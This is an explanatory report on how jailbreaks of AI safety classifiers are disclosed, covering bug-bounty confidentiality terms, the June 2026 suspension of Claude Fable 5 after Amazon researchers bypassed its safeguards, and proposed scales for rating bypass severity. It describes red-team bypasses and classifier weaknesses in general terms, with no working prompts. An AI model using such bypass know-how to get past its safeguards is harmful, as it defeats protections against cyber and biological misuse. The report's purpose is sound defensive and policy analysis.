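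| OpenAI's biology bounty | Accepted applicants who sign an agreement | Yes | Only with OpenAI's consent | Only with OpenAI's consent |

Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) describes the closed bounty, which runs through HackerOne, a platform that hosts bounties for many companies. Anthropic gives accepted applicants a set of harmful biology questions and free access to a version of its latest model with the safety classifiers running. To win the full reward, a participant must find a new universal bypass that draws detailed and accurate answers to those questions. Anthropic grades the answers by an internal rubric, at its sole discretion.

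Participants may say publicly that the programme exists and that they took part. Without Anthropic's consent, they may not reveal any bypasses ("even resolved ones"), the questions, how the classifiers work, or anything about the models they tested. Anthropic may use, share or publish whatever they submit, indefinitely.

The cyber programme has almost the opposite terms. Anthropic launched it on the same platform after the US government suspended access to Fable 5 over an alleged cyber bypass. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, anyone can submit a bypass without signing anything, tell other affected developers, and publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. The programme covers only one subject in one model, and it pays nothing.

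Barton-Cooper and Gleave think Anthropic treats cyber and biology bypasses so differently more because of outside pressure than because of the severity of the risk. The timing supports them, because Anthropic badly needed to show the government a credible process for cyber bypasses and had no equivalent emergency in biology. But there is also a respectable reason for stricter rules in biology. If a bypassed model writes code that attacks a flaw in a program, the program's maker can usually patch the flaw. Protecting people against a pathogen is harder, and correct instructions stay dangerous long after the developer has closed the bypass that produced them. This justifies keeping transcripts secret permanently, but not forbidding a researcher to say that a bypass existed and that Anthropic fixed it.

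### Is there a safe route outside the bounties?

Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* (2026) links to a form that anyone can use to report universal bypasses that elicit information about biological threats. The page attaches no confidentiality condition. In an essay dated almost five months later, Barton-Cooper and Gleave claim that a researcher who isn't accepted onto a bounty, or won't agree to permanent silence, has no safe way to report a weapons-related bypass to developers, which is too strong a claim in Anthropic's case.

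The form seems to have begun with a narrower purpose. In a May 2025 update to *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, Anthropic said it would accept reports of universal biology bypasses found on public platforms such as social media. On the 2026 page, the company invites people to submit universal bypasses they have identified, so researchers can now use the form to report their own discoveries.

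The form is safe for the public because it gets the bypass to Anthropic without exposing it to attackers, but it gives the researcher no assurances. On the page, Anthropic offers no acknowledgement, no deadline for a fix and no payment. It thanks people for helping but doesn't promise to refrain from legal action against someone who tested the model to find the bypass. The form also doesn't cover narrow bypasses in biology, or universal ones that only help with chemical weapons.

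Security researchers usually rely on a safe harbour, a company's promise not to sue people who test its products in good faith and follow its rules. Piao and colleagues found one in 67 percent of the policies that mention AI, compared with 18 percent of those that don't. But trying to get harmful answers from a chatbot generally breaks its usage policy. If the company also excludes bypasses from its disclosure programme, the researcher can't be sure the promise applies.

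A disclosure policy that Anthropic (2026) closed to new reports on 7 May left it unclear whether the company's promises to researchers covered the work of finding a bypass. Anthropic promised not to take legal action against researchers who followed the policy, and to acknowledge their reports within three business days. It welcomed reports of bypasses by email, with enough detail for its staff to replicate them, but the policy's exclusions included "red-teaming, adversarial testing of our models".

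Barton-Cooper and Gleave's account is more accurate if read as a description of the industry as a whole. FAR.AI has had mixed results even though it tests models for several developers and knows people at others, so researchers without those contacts can expect less success. Gleave says that developers listen to FAR.AI's findings, but that they dispute how severe the bypasses are, decide alone when to update their safeguards and don't guarantee that they will act on any given report.

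### Confidentiality before and after a fix

The case for confidentiality is strong before a bypass is fixed, because both the bypass and the model's answers could help attackers. A confidentiality agreement also lets the developer share material it would otherwise withhold. For example, Anthropic could hardly give its list of harmful questions to strangers who were free to post it online.

Some of this still applies after a fix. The old prompts could lead attackers to a variant that still works, which is a good reason to withhold them, perhaps for years. But a researcher who disclosed only that she had found a universal bypass in March and that the company had blocked it in April would tell attackers almost nothing, and customers would learn that the model had been open to misuse for about a month.

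Indefinite silence also makes a developer's good news less believable. When nobody wins a bounty, the developer can announce that its safeguards withstood months of expert attack. Participants can't publish the results, so the public learns about any winners only if the developer decides to disclose them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave observe that developers like to boast about surviving outside tests. Readers who know how the agreements work should discount such claims, including the true ones, so a developer with a good record would probably gain from letting participants speak.

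Strict terms may also put people off taking part. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, has asked why researchers would accept an NDA just to tell an organisation what is wrong with it, when they may not be paid. Users of the technology forum Hacker News complained that OpenAI's biology bounty for GPT-5.5 gives participants no recourse if OpenAI rejects their reports, and gives people outside the programme no responsible way to report. Forum comments are weak evidence of how many capable people stay away. But those who stay away still have their bypasses, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that many publish them on X. Others could sell theirs. According to the essay, Anthropic has written that a lack of legitimate, well-paid channels may tempt a malicious researcher towards the black market.

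Anthropic's terms give researchers who find a biology bypass an unusually stark choice. They can accept up to $35,000 and stay silent, or use the form and receive no payment but possibly keep the freedom to talk. Software companies have attached similar restrictions to bounties for some years, and legal scholars have criticised these restrictions for weakening the older custom of a short embargo. A developer that pays for a bypass has a fair claim to the technique and to time for a fix, but it is harder to see why the payment should also buy permanent silence about the safeguards having failed.

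### Other developers and governments

Confidentiality terms do the most damage when a bypass works on several companies' models. The biology bounty's ban on disclosing a bypass outside the programme appears to cover telling OpenAI or Google. Barton-Cooper and Gleave consider both bounties' agreements legally ambiguous on this point, and a cautious researcher would assume that they forbid it. By contrast, in the disclosure policy it closed in May, Anthropic asked researchers who found a flaw in several AI services to report it to every affected organisation, and said it would never try to restrict them.

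OpenAI's disclosure rules depend on who found the flaw. Its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* covers flaws that OpenAI finds in other companies' products, and in certain circumstances lets OpenAI tell government cybersecurity bodies or the public about them without the vendor's consent. An outsider who reports a bypass through OpenAI's own bounty has no such freedom, because the bounty's confidentiality agreement covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications.

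The developer that receives a report can warn other developers even if the researcher can't. The Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement includes Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the members to publish how much they use it. Without those figures, outsiders can't tell whether a bypass reported to one member usually reaches the others. A company may hesitate to tell its rivals that its safeguards failed, and a developer outside the agreement may hear nothing.

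Some governments have models tested for bypasses. AISI uses its own researchers, and FAR.AI tests released models for the European Union's AI Office. Other governments get information from the developer. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5*, for example, describes how the company went through Amazon's report on the model with the US government. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic also plans to give designated government partners more early access to future models that materially advance capabilities. A government with neither testers nor an arrangement with a developer depends on what people choose to tell it, and anyone who has signed a bounty agreement needs the company's permission to share findings with it.

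FLARE-AI, the reporting tool that can pass reports to CERT/CC, might help with both problems. Researchers from six American universities released it in July 2026. One report could lead CERT/CC to contact every affected developer, so the finder wouldn't need to search for the right person at each company. The tool is at an early stage and depends on developers engaging with it.

Researchers should also consider which channel to use first. If they submit a bypass to a confidential bounty, they will need the company's permission before reporting it through FLARE-AI. Starting with FLARE-AI avoids this, but Anthropic pays only for new bypasses and might not count one it has already heard about from CERT/CC. Bounties therefore encourage researchers to tell only one company about a bypass that affects many models.

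### Proposals for better channels

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose several changes that each developer could make on its own. The easiest is a narrower confidentiality agreement. It would let researchers give a high-level account of a bypass after a fix or embargo, and it would make exceptions for telling governments and other affected developers. Anthropic already accepts most of this for cyber bypasses, so it would mainly have to extend those terms to biology and keep the transcripts secret. To limit leaks, the exceptions could name a specific contact at each developer and government body.

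The paper also recommends that each developer publish its rules for judging severity, in enough detail for a specialist to work out whether a bypass qualifies, and ideally let an independent expert hear appeals. This would help researchers who can't tell why a company rejected their report. In biology, however, a sufficiently precise list of which answers earn the most money could also show which information is most dangerous. A developer could publish the general criteria and show the full rubric only to participants and whoever hears the appeals.

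Another proposal is to keep reporting channels open all year and for many kinds of harm. Some bounties run for only a month or two and cover a very specific attack, so a researcher who finds something else, or finds that attack at another time, can't submit it. Anthropic's biology bounty already accepts reports at any time from people it has admitted.

In the post *From bugs to bypasses*, Britain's AI Security Institute and the NCSC broadly welcome the bounty programmes at OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Infosecurity Magazine, they recommend that a developer define the scope clearly, so that participants know what counts as success. They also want the developer to review its own safeguards, and deal with the weaknesses it finds, before inviting outsiders. Otherwise it would pay for reports of weaknesses its staff already knew about.

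Existing channels meet these standards unevenly. Anthropic makes the target fairly clear by giving participants the questions that a bypass has to answer, but keeping its rubric internal makes the target less clear. Google's thumbs-down button does not meet the agencies' further recommendation that reports be easy to track and reproduce. The agencies also warn that sorting through reports can take a lot of work, and that a developer needs good basic security before it starts. Security is especially important for bypass reports because the working attacks in them are valuable to thieves.

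The agencies leave several questions open, including how public a programme should be and how companies could cooperate on attacks that transfer between models. Barton-Cooper and Gleave answer both with an independent clearinghouse, modelled on CERT/CC. It would accept reports all year from people whose identity it had checked, and grade the reports by a common standard. It would then notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under a limited embargo. Afterwards it would help the researcher publish, and pay a reward from a fund that participating developers contribute to. Piao and colleagues cite earlier proposals along these lines, which called for standardised reports, legal protection for researchers and ways to pass warnings along the supply chain.

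A clearinghouse would stop a single company from suppressing a report, and researchers would no longer have to guess whom to contact. But it would also hold unfixed attacks on every leading model in one place, and sending each attack to many recipients would make a leak more likely. The clearinghouse could reduce the risk by first telling developers only the name of the attack class and its effect, then releasing the prompts only to those that need them for testing. It could also delete its own copy once the fixes work.

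It would still need a way to handle developers that ignore it. It could set a fixed deadline, as CERT/CC does, and then publish a statement that the bypass exists, including the model's name, what the bypass lets people do and how long the developer has known. Moonshot would then have had a deadline to respond, and Mindgard wouldn't have needed the BBC's involvement.

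## The Claude Fable 5 suspension of June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. Two days later US officials heard that researchers at Amazon had bypassed its safeguards, and on 12 June the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to the model. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it took Fable 5 offline for everyone. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access on 1 July. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes the order as the first time the US government explicitly limited the release of a leading AI model.

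Anthropic called the bypass minor, while the government called it serious. Nobody published the report describing it, so the public could not use it to judge which assessment was right.

The order also covered Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to vetted organisations, which used it to find and repair flaws in important software. Fable 5 had safety classifiers that passed suspicious requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. These classifiers were the main safeguard stopping public users from using Mythos's hacking abilities.

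### What Anthropic disclosed at launch

On the night of the order, Anthropic published its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. The company wrote that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to narrow bypasses, that universal ones will probably be found, and that it had "stated this clearly" at the launch.

The launch post supports about half of this. Anthropic wrote that it is "likely impossible to completely prevent universal jailbreaks", and that it aimed to make any that remained slow and costly enough to catch before people used them at scale. The body of the post has no similar statement about narrow bypasses. A careful reader could infer that they existed, because Anthropic said only that it had seen no successful bypasses on "more complex and realistic tasks", but someone reading quickly would have remembered the opening line, which called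 Fable 5 "safe for general use".

Anthropic gave more detail in the system card, which SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public* summarises. Participants in a bug bounty made about 100,000 attempts and found two bypasses, each limited to a fairly simple task. Anthropic's automated attacker succeeded 5.4 percent of the time against Fable 5, compared with 56.6 percent against Opus 4.8. AISI took a few hours to find a bypass for single requests about finding and exploiting software flaws. After about two days, it could also get the model to take malicious actions in several steps, though not to complete a long attack. AISI cautioned that the time it took did not measure how robust the safeguards were.

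The system card therefore contained a good existence statement on the first day. It identified who had bypassed the safeguards, in which subject, how far and how fast, without revealing a technique. AISI's bypass also seems to have had much the same scope as Amazon's, and possibly a wider one. Yet in the published accounts of the following days, officials refer to a company's warning and never to AISI's result, evidently because a phone call from a chief executive alarmed them more than a paragraph in a long technical document.

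### Who heard about the bypass, and when

Amazon probably told Anthropic about the bypass before it told the government. According to Herrera and Nolan, Amazon's researchers found the bypass while testing the new model, and Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did so the same day. This account comes from two unnamed people familiar with Amazon. No published account gives the date Amazon told Anthropic, but the model had been public only since Tuesday, so Anthropic probably knew at most two days before the government did.

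Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies called officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning. It's unclear whether Amazon was testing on its own initiative. Fortune (2026) cites a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. If so, the government was expecting the results, and Amazon did nothing unusual by sharing them. Amazon's spokesperson said only that governments often seek the company's advice on security risks and that it doesn't discuss the details.

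Two officials gave the government's side on the record. David Sacks, co-chair of the president's council of science advisers, posted an account on X on 13 June. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reproduces part of it. He wrote that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had reported the bypass, that the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. Sacks said he believed this to be true after talking with people inside and outside government, so he may not have been present for any of it.

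In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, according to S&P Global (2026). Asked whether his bureau had done the evaluation, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the department's testing body for AI. He would neither confirm nor deny that Jassy had raised concerns.

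Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick did not explain in his letter why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026), although he cited laws on civilian technology that an adversary's military intelligence could use. Officials may also have had reasons other than Amazon's finding, which may have triggered an order that some of them already wanted. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out. Semafor's source said the White House suspected that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos, but Anthropic says nobody raised this in the talks about the bypass.

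Accounts also differ on whether Anthropic refused to act. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade the company to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave it 90 minutes to take both models down and provided no details of the threat. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), a source on the administration's side says Anthropic first responded that the problem wasn't real and that it would do nothing. A source close to Anthropic denies that the company refused to resolve the issue. These accounts could all be partly true if Anthropic offered to discuss the bypass but wouldn't withdraw the model during the discussions.

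Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. It applied to foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including those who worked for Anthropic. The model stopped answering at 9:59 p.m., according to a script Simon Willison was running to check it.

### How Anthropic's account changed

Anthropic described the bypass on 12 June, a few hours after receiving the letter, and again on 30 June, when the controls ended. The two descriptions differ in several ways.

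| | 12 June | 30 June |
|---|---|---|
| What Amazon found | A "potential" narrow bypass | A method of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards |
| What the model produced | A small number of minor, previously known vulnerabilities | A number of vulnerabilities and, in one case, code showing how to exploit one |
| What other models can do | Publicly available models can find the same vulnerabilities without a bypass | Less capable models can find them, and all eight models tested can produce the same exploit code |
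| What Anthropic did | Took the models offline under protest | Trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99 percent of cases |

The exploit code is the most important addition. Defenders routinely look for flaws, and a list of known flaws is of limited use to an attacker. Code that exploits a flaw is closer to an attack, though defenders write it too.

Anthropic very likely knew about the code on 12 June. It had read a report on the bypass by then and had privately sent a research paper to Katie Moussouris, the bug-bounty pioneer, apparently before the order. Moussouris writes in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the work described in the paper ended with scripts for testing whether patches worked. Such scripts often try to trigger the flaw, so they may well include the code that Anthropic mentioned later.

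It is not certain that Anthropic had reviewed the report the government relied on. *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, a blog post Willison (2026) wrote that night, quotes Anthropic as saying it had reviewed "the report". The version now on Anthropic's site reads "a report that we believe is the basis of the government's directive". Anthropic seems to have realised it couldn't be sure the government was relying on the same document. It also said the government had given it only verbal evidence.

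The first statement was incomplete. Nothing in it is demonstrably false, but a reader would have concluded that the model had only pointed out some old bugs. Anthropic could have mentioned the code and still defended itself, since it believed weaker models could match everything in the report. The company was writing in a hurry, which may explain the omission, but Anthropic took eighteen days to correct it.

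Anthropic also changed its view of whether its safeguards had failed. According to Axios, its officials argued during the talks on 12 June that Amazon's finding did not demonstrate a flaw in Fable 5's safety systems. In *Redeploying Fable 5*, posted on 30 June, Anthropic reconciled this position with the new classifier. It explained that it deliberately sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, which creates a safety margin around the dangerous ones. Some bypasses only reach behaviour inside that margin, and Anthropic says Amazon's was one of them.

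The explanation is sensible but only partly fits this case. In the same post, Anthropic uses finding security vulnerabilities as its example of an ambiguous request, since it could serve defence or attack. By that classification, Amazon's researchers had got past the margin and into the ambiguous area, but were still well short of what Anthropic considers clearly harmful, such as building a chain of exploits.

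### The new classifier and CAISI's view of it

The figure of over 99 percent comes from Anthropic and applies only to the specific technique in Amazon's report. Anthropic doesn't say how many attempts it made or whether it tried variations. It says that in the few cases that get through, the model may give information too vague to help an attacker.

The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. At launch, Anthropic said that its safeguards triggered in fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average, and it did not update that figure on 30 June. Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour, and that trying would make the model worse for defenders. If Anthropic's figures are right, she was too pessimistic about whether it could be fixed, but she was right that the attempt would make the model worse for defenders.

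According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". CAISI doesn't appear to have published this assessment or the tests behind it. If Anthropic is paraphrasing fairly, CAISI, which Kessler named when asked about the government's analysis, thought highly of the safeguards that the order treated as inadequate. CAISI may have reached its view only after the order, or the evaluation Kessler had in mind may have concerned Mythos's abilities more than Fable's safeguards.

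### The case for caution and the case against a recall

The government had good reasons to worry. Anthropic itself says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts, and Fable 5 is the same model with safeguards. Sacks asked how a bypass could be anything other than serious if it let people operate what he called a cyberweapon. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* argues more carefully that if people can easily bypass the safeguards, Fable 5 could pose risks that would prompt government intervention in any other technology.

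The warning was also more credible because it came from Amazon, which had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and had little to gain from embarrassing it. On 11 June nobody could be sure how far the technique reached, and a successful attack on a bank may do permanent damage, whereas a model can be restored after a few weeks offline. It was also reasonable to ask for a fix, since Anthropic blocked the technique in less than three weeks.

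Anthropic's main objection depends on whether the bypass let attackers do anything new. If free or cheaper models could already do the same work, withdrawing Fable 5 did not hinder attackers. The company also argued that recalling models over narrow bypasses would halt nearly all new releases in the industry. This is hard to dispute, because AISI reliably finds bypasses. According to press accounts cited by Herrera and Nolan, officials insisted on safeguards that nobody could bypass, which no developer knows how to build.

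An administration official told Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats because they fell short of the level Mythos had set. That explains why the government watched Anthropic more closely, but the dispute was about what this bypass let people do. The order also took Mythos 5 away from vetted defenders, who were allowed to use its full abilities and did not need a bypass.

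However, Anthropic's comparison with other models shows only that the examples in Amazon's report were easy. The technique might also work on harder ones. A useful test would apply it to flaws that weaker models can't find or exploit. Anthropic says that the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but its post describes no such test.

On the public evidence, the government would have been justified in sending Anthropic written details and a deadline of a few days to fix the problem. A 90-minute ultimatum followed by a worldwide shutdown the same evening is much harder to justify, unless officials knew something they still haven't disclosed.

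### What outsiders could not judge

Moussouris believes she was the only outside expert who had read the paper when she wrote about it. She sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee and told The Atlantic that Anthropic wasn't paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026), but Anthropic chose her as a reader. More than a hundred security experts called for the government to rescind the order, according to Techzine. Moussouris acknowledges that colleagues who signed an open letter had not seen the paper, so their signatures are very little evidence about the bypass, though they are good evidence that security professionals wanted the model back.

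Without the report, outsiders had no way to judge:

- how often the technique worked, and how much skilled human effort it needed
- whether it would have worked on harder targets
- how serious the vulnerabilities were, and what the exploit code could do
- whether the blocking rate of over 99 percent would hold for close variations.

They also didn't know when Amazon had told Anthropic, how Anthropic had replied, or what the government's own evaluation contained. Amazon's report might not have answered these questions, but the companies and the government could have.

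None of these answers requires a working attack. Amazon could have published success rates, the number of targets and a general description of the results on a single page. Instead, an outline of the technique reached the press within days, while most of the evidence about its severity stayed private. A good existence statement does roughly the reverse, giving evidence of severity while withholding the technique. The leak probably did little harm, because Fable 5 was offline by then and Anthropic had time to build the new classifier before bringing the model back.

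### What Anthropic promised the government

The Commerce Department lifted the controls in two stages. On 26 June it allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5 again. The letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), says Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", without elaborating. On 30 June the department withdrew the remaining controls. In a letter reported by Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman for Reuters, Lutnick said Anthropic had agreed to work on protocols for its current and future models and to tell the government about any malicious activity.

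In its own post, Anthropic says that when it identifies a significant bypass or pattern of misuse, it will investigate quickly, decide how urgent the problem is and notify the appropriate officials. It will then share the safeguards it builds in response, so that the government can test them independently. It also promises to show officials its threat reports before publishing them, and to take part in a federal clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities set up under an executive order of 2 June. Its promised early access to future models will include their safeguards. Anthropic says it will also provide staff and computing power for joint research and help develop a voluntary industry standard.

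Under these terms, Anthropic should tell the government about the next serious bypass, with some analysis, before an investor does. But Anthropic doesn't define "significant" or say how many hours or days "quickly" means. Its promise to notify also covers only government officials, so customers, who lost the model overnight in June, would still depend on whatever Anthropic chose to publish.

The commitments are voluntary in form, but Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic failed to keep them. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models. This threat gives developers a reason to keep their promises, but also a reason to decide that a bypass isn't significant enough to report, since the last report led to Anthropic losing its newest product for more than two weeks. The arrangement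 will work better if someone other than the developer helps decide what counts as significant. Anthropic has begun drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

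## How the severity of a bypass is rated

Anthropic and the US government disagreed in June 2026 about how serious the Fable 5 bypass was, and they had no common scale for rating it. Anthropic published a draft scale in July, and the Frontier Model Forum published the first version of its own in November.

A severity rating describes what a bypass lets people do, and many techniques could have the same effect. A developer can therefore say that a bypass gives expert-level help with several kinds of cyberattack without revealing the prompts. Software companies already disclose severity this way using the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which scores flaws from 0 to 10. According to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, Anthropic explicitly modelled its proposal for rating jailbreaks on CVSS.

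### Anthropic's draft scale

The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale has five levels: informational (CJS-0), low, medium, high and critical (CJS-4). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below it. An assessor scores the bypass on four axes:

- Capability gain is how far the bypass takes an attacker beyond the tools and information already available. The top score of 4 is for output that matches an expert's work or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if someone misuses it.
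- Breadth is how many targets, tasks or types of attack the technique works on. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores 0.
- Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill someone who knows the technique needs to produce a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique. A public technique gets full marks. One that takes months of specialist work to find, or that a trusted reporter is keeping confidential, scores 0. SecurityBrief UK describes a step in between, for techniques that a standard testing effort would turn up.

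Capability gain concerns skill in hacking, while ease of weaponisation concerns skill in using language models, so a bypass might require an expert prompter but produce attacks that would impress a professional hacker. Unreliable output lowers the capability gain because the attacker still needs expertise to pick out the few answers that work.

The assessor adds up the four scores, and the sum determines a provisional level. If the capability gain is zero, however, the assessor stops scoring and rates the bypass CJS-0, regardless of the other axes.

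The scale needs this exception because a score of 0 on one axis doesn't reduce the points added from the others. Anthropic describes the levels as logarithmic in spirit. If each point multiplied the danger by three, a bypass with 2 points on one axis and 1 on another would be 9 × 3 = 27 times as dangerous as one with no points, the same as a bypass with 3 points on a single axis. A score of 0 would multiply the danger by one, leaving it unchanged. Without the exception, a bypass that gave attackers nothing new could still reach a high level by being broad, easy to use and public.

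An assessor may raise the provisional level but never lower it. Anthropic gives three examples of when to raise it. The model may have produced something alarming in itself, such as a new critical flaw in widely used software, even if the technique is narrow or unreliable. The developer may have no prospect of a fix. Or the bypass may combine with other unfixed ones to create a much greater risk.

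### The Frontier Model Forum's framework

The Forum's Jailbreak Rating Framework 1.0 also has four dimensions, which closely match Anthropic's. Kumari's *Explained* lists them as capability gain, capability scope, ease of deployment and ease of discovery. Anthropic belongs to the Forum, so the resemblance isn't surprising.

Ferreira (2026) explains in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* that each dimension gets a score from 0 to 3, and the final rating combines severity with likelihood. The two capability scores measure how much damage the bypass could do, and the two ease scores measure how likely somebody is to cause that damage. Capability gain also sets a minimum and a maximum for the final rating.

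Two very different bypasses could get the same number of points on Anthropic's scale. One gives attackers a slight advantage but is universal, easy to use and widely available online. The other gives them expert abilities against a single target, and hardly anyone could find it. An assessor could use discretion to raise the second bypass's rating, but not to lower the first's. The Forum's framework doesn't rely on discretion here, because its ceiling keeps the first from getting a high rating and its floor keeps the second from getting a low one. The Forum's design seems better, especially if the people doing the scoring have an interest in the result.

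Version 1.0 is open for comment until 21 December 2026. The Forum plans to test it on different bypasses. According to Ferreira, the Forum advises against relying on it yet. Anthropic calls its own scale an early draft. A developer that quotes a rating from either one now should call it provisional and explain each score.

### One invented bypass, scored three times

Suppose a researcher finds a bypass in a leading model after five months of searching. The bypass gets the model to find several types of serious flaws in hospital software that only top specialists could otherwise find. Anyone who has the technique can use it with little skill. The researcher tells only the developer.

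In January the technique leaks onto a public message board. By the following December, the developer has fixed nothing, and cheap models from several companies can find the same flaws for anyone who asks. The table shows how the scores change. The Forum's numbers are ones that an assessor might plausibly give.

| | Reported privately | After the leak | After weaker models catch up |
|---|---|---|---|
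| CJS capability gain | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| CJS breadth and ease of weaponisation | Both well above 0 | Unchanged | Not scored |
| CJS discoverability | 0 | Full marks | Not scored |
| CJS result | Provisional level from the sum | Higher sum, so the same level or a higher one | CJS-0 |
| Forum capability gain | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Forum ease of discovery | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Forum result | High severity, low likelihood | High severity, high likelihood | At or near the bottom, because of the ceiling |

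The model behaves identically in all three columns. The leak raises the rating because more people can now use the bypass, and the progress of other models lowers it because the bypass no longer gives people anything they couldn't get from those models. Both changes make sense if the rating is meant to measure the danger at that moment. But someone who saw only the first and last ratings might think the developer had fixed the problem.

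Neither scale covers what a bypassed system is able to do, which a hospital would also need to know. Kumari reports Microsoft's view that the severity of an incident depends on its consequences, such as unauthorised access to data, and not on the technique alone. A bypassed chatbot that can only write text is less dangerous to its owner than a bypassed agent that can open patient records, but the bypass has the same rating in both cases.

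Software security has dealt with this by adding other systems alongside CVSS, including two that Resilient Cyber discusses. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the chance that attackers will use a flaw in the next 30 days. With Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), an organisation answers a series of questions about its own situation to reach a decision, such as whether to patch immediately. AI customers have no equivalent of either, so they have to start from the developer's rating and work out for themselves how likely an attack is and how to respond.

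### Secrecy keeps the rating low

Both scales rate a bypass as more severe if the technique has been published. A developer that persuades researchers to stay silent therefore gets a lower severity rating without improving its safeguards. If the developer's bounty paid by severity, a researcher who kept the technique secret would also earn less than one whose finding had leaked.

Rating a bypass as less severe when fewer people know about it is partly justified. A bypass known to one trustworthy person is less dangerous than one known to thousands, and a scale that ignored the difference would lead developers to treat the two as equally urgent. The Forum's floor also limits how much secrecy can lower the rating of a bypass with a large capability gain.

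But the developer can't know that only one person has the technique. Anthropic's wording makes this problem worse, because a technique scores 0 if it takes months of specialist work "and/or" a trusted reporter keeps it confidential. Read literally, that wording gives a 0 to a bypass that a competent attacker could find in an afternoon, as long as the reporter keeps quiet. Yet Anthropic also gives the highest score to a technique so easy to find that it might as well be public. The final version should make clear that confidentiality lowers the score only for techniques that are hard to find.

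CVSS offers a partial solution. Its base score describes the flaw itself, and separate measures cover whether attack code is in circulation, so publishing an attack doesn't change the base score. AI developers could likewise publish the capability scores without the scores for ease, so that keeping an attack secret would not lower the public severity rating.

It would also be safer to publish only the scores for capability gain and breadth while a bypass is unfixed. Customers can learn from those what could go wrong. If a developer announces that an unfixed bypass is easy to find and use, attackers learn that a search would take little effort and probably succeed. The developer can share the scores for ease of finding and ease of use privately with governments and other developers, then publish them once a block is working.

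### The baseline moves

Anthropic illustrates the moving baseline with Log4Shell, a flaw made public in December 2021 in a very widely used piece of software. A bypass that got a model to find Log4Shell at that time, when no other tool could, would have received a serious rating, but one that does so today is rated CJS-0 because every scanner detects the flaw.

The same reasoning affects what Anthropic's classifiers block. The company sorts cyber requests into prohibited uses, high-risk and low-risk uses that could serve attack or defence, and benign uses. Finding a vulnerability is high-risk if other widely available models can't easily find it, and low-risk if they can. So a request may move from high-risk to low-risk because a competitor has released a better model.

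This is reasonable up to a point, because blocking help that is freely available elsewhere inconveniences defenders and barely slows attackers. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) also notes that a capability that is advanced today may later become common defensive practice.

Deciding what belongs in the baseline is harder. Suppose three companies' models can all write the same dangerous attack code, but only after a bypass. If each company counts the other two bypassed models as tools attackers already have, each can give its own bypass a capability gain of zero. No company would then have a reason to fix its bypass, even though attackers would lose the ability if all three did.

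A better rule would count only what other models do with their safeguards working. Models with published weights would be an exception, because people can remove their safeguards. Anthropic seems to have accepted something like this in June, when it stressed that other models could find the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report without a bypass. Its draft scale compares a bypass with "comparable publicly deployed resources", which could also cover models whose safeguards have been bypassed.

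Someone also has to keep measuring the baseline. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) called a similar baselining problem an open question that might benefit from common practices across the industry. Until companies agree on such practices, a rating should include its date and name the models and tools the assessor used for comparison. If the rating later falls, the developer should say whether it fixed the bypass or the rest of the industry caught up.

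### Developers grade themselves

Under either scale, the developer will often be the first to rate a bypass in its own model, and sometimes no one else will. The developer has an incentive to give it a low rating.

An assessor can use discretion to raise a CJS level but not to lower it. This rule gives less protection than it appears to, because the assessor also uses judgement before adding up the total, when deciding whether output is truly expert-level or whether another tool could have produced it. The decision about capability gain matters most, because a score of zero ends the scoring.

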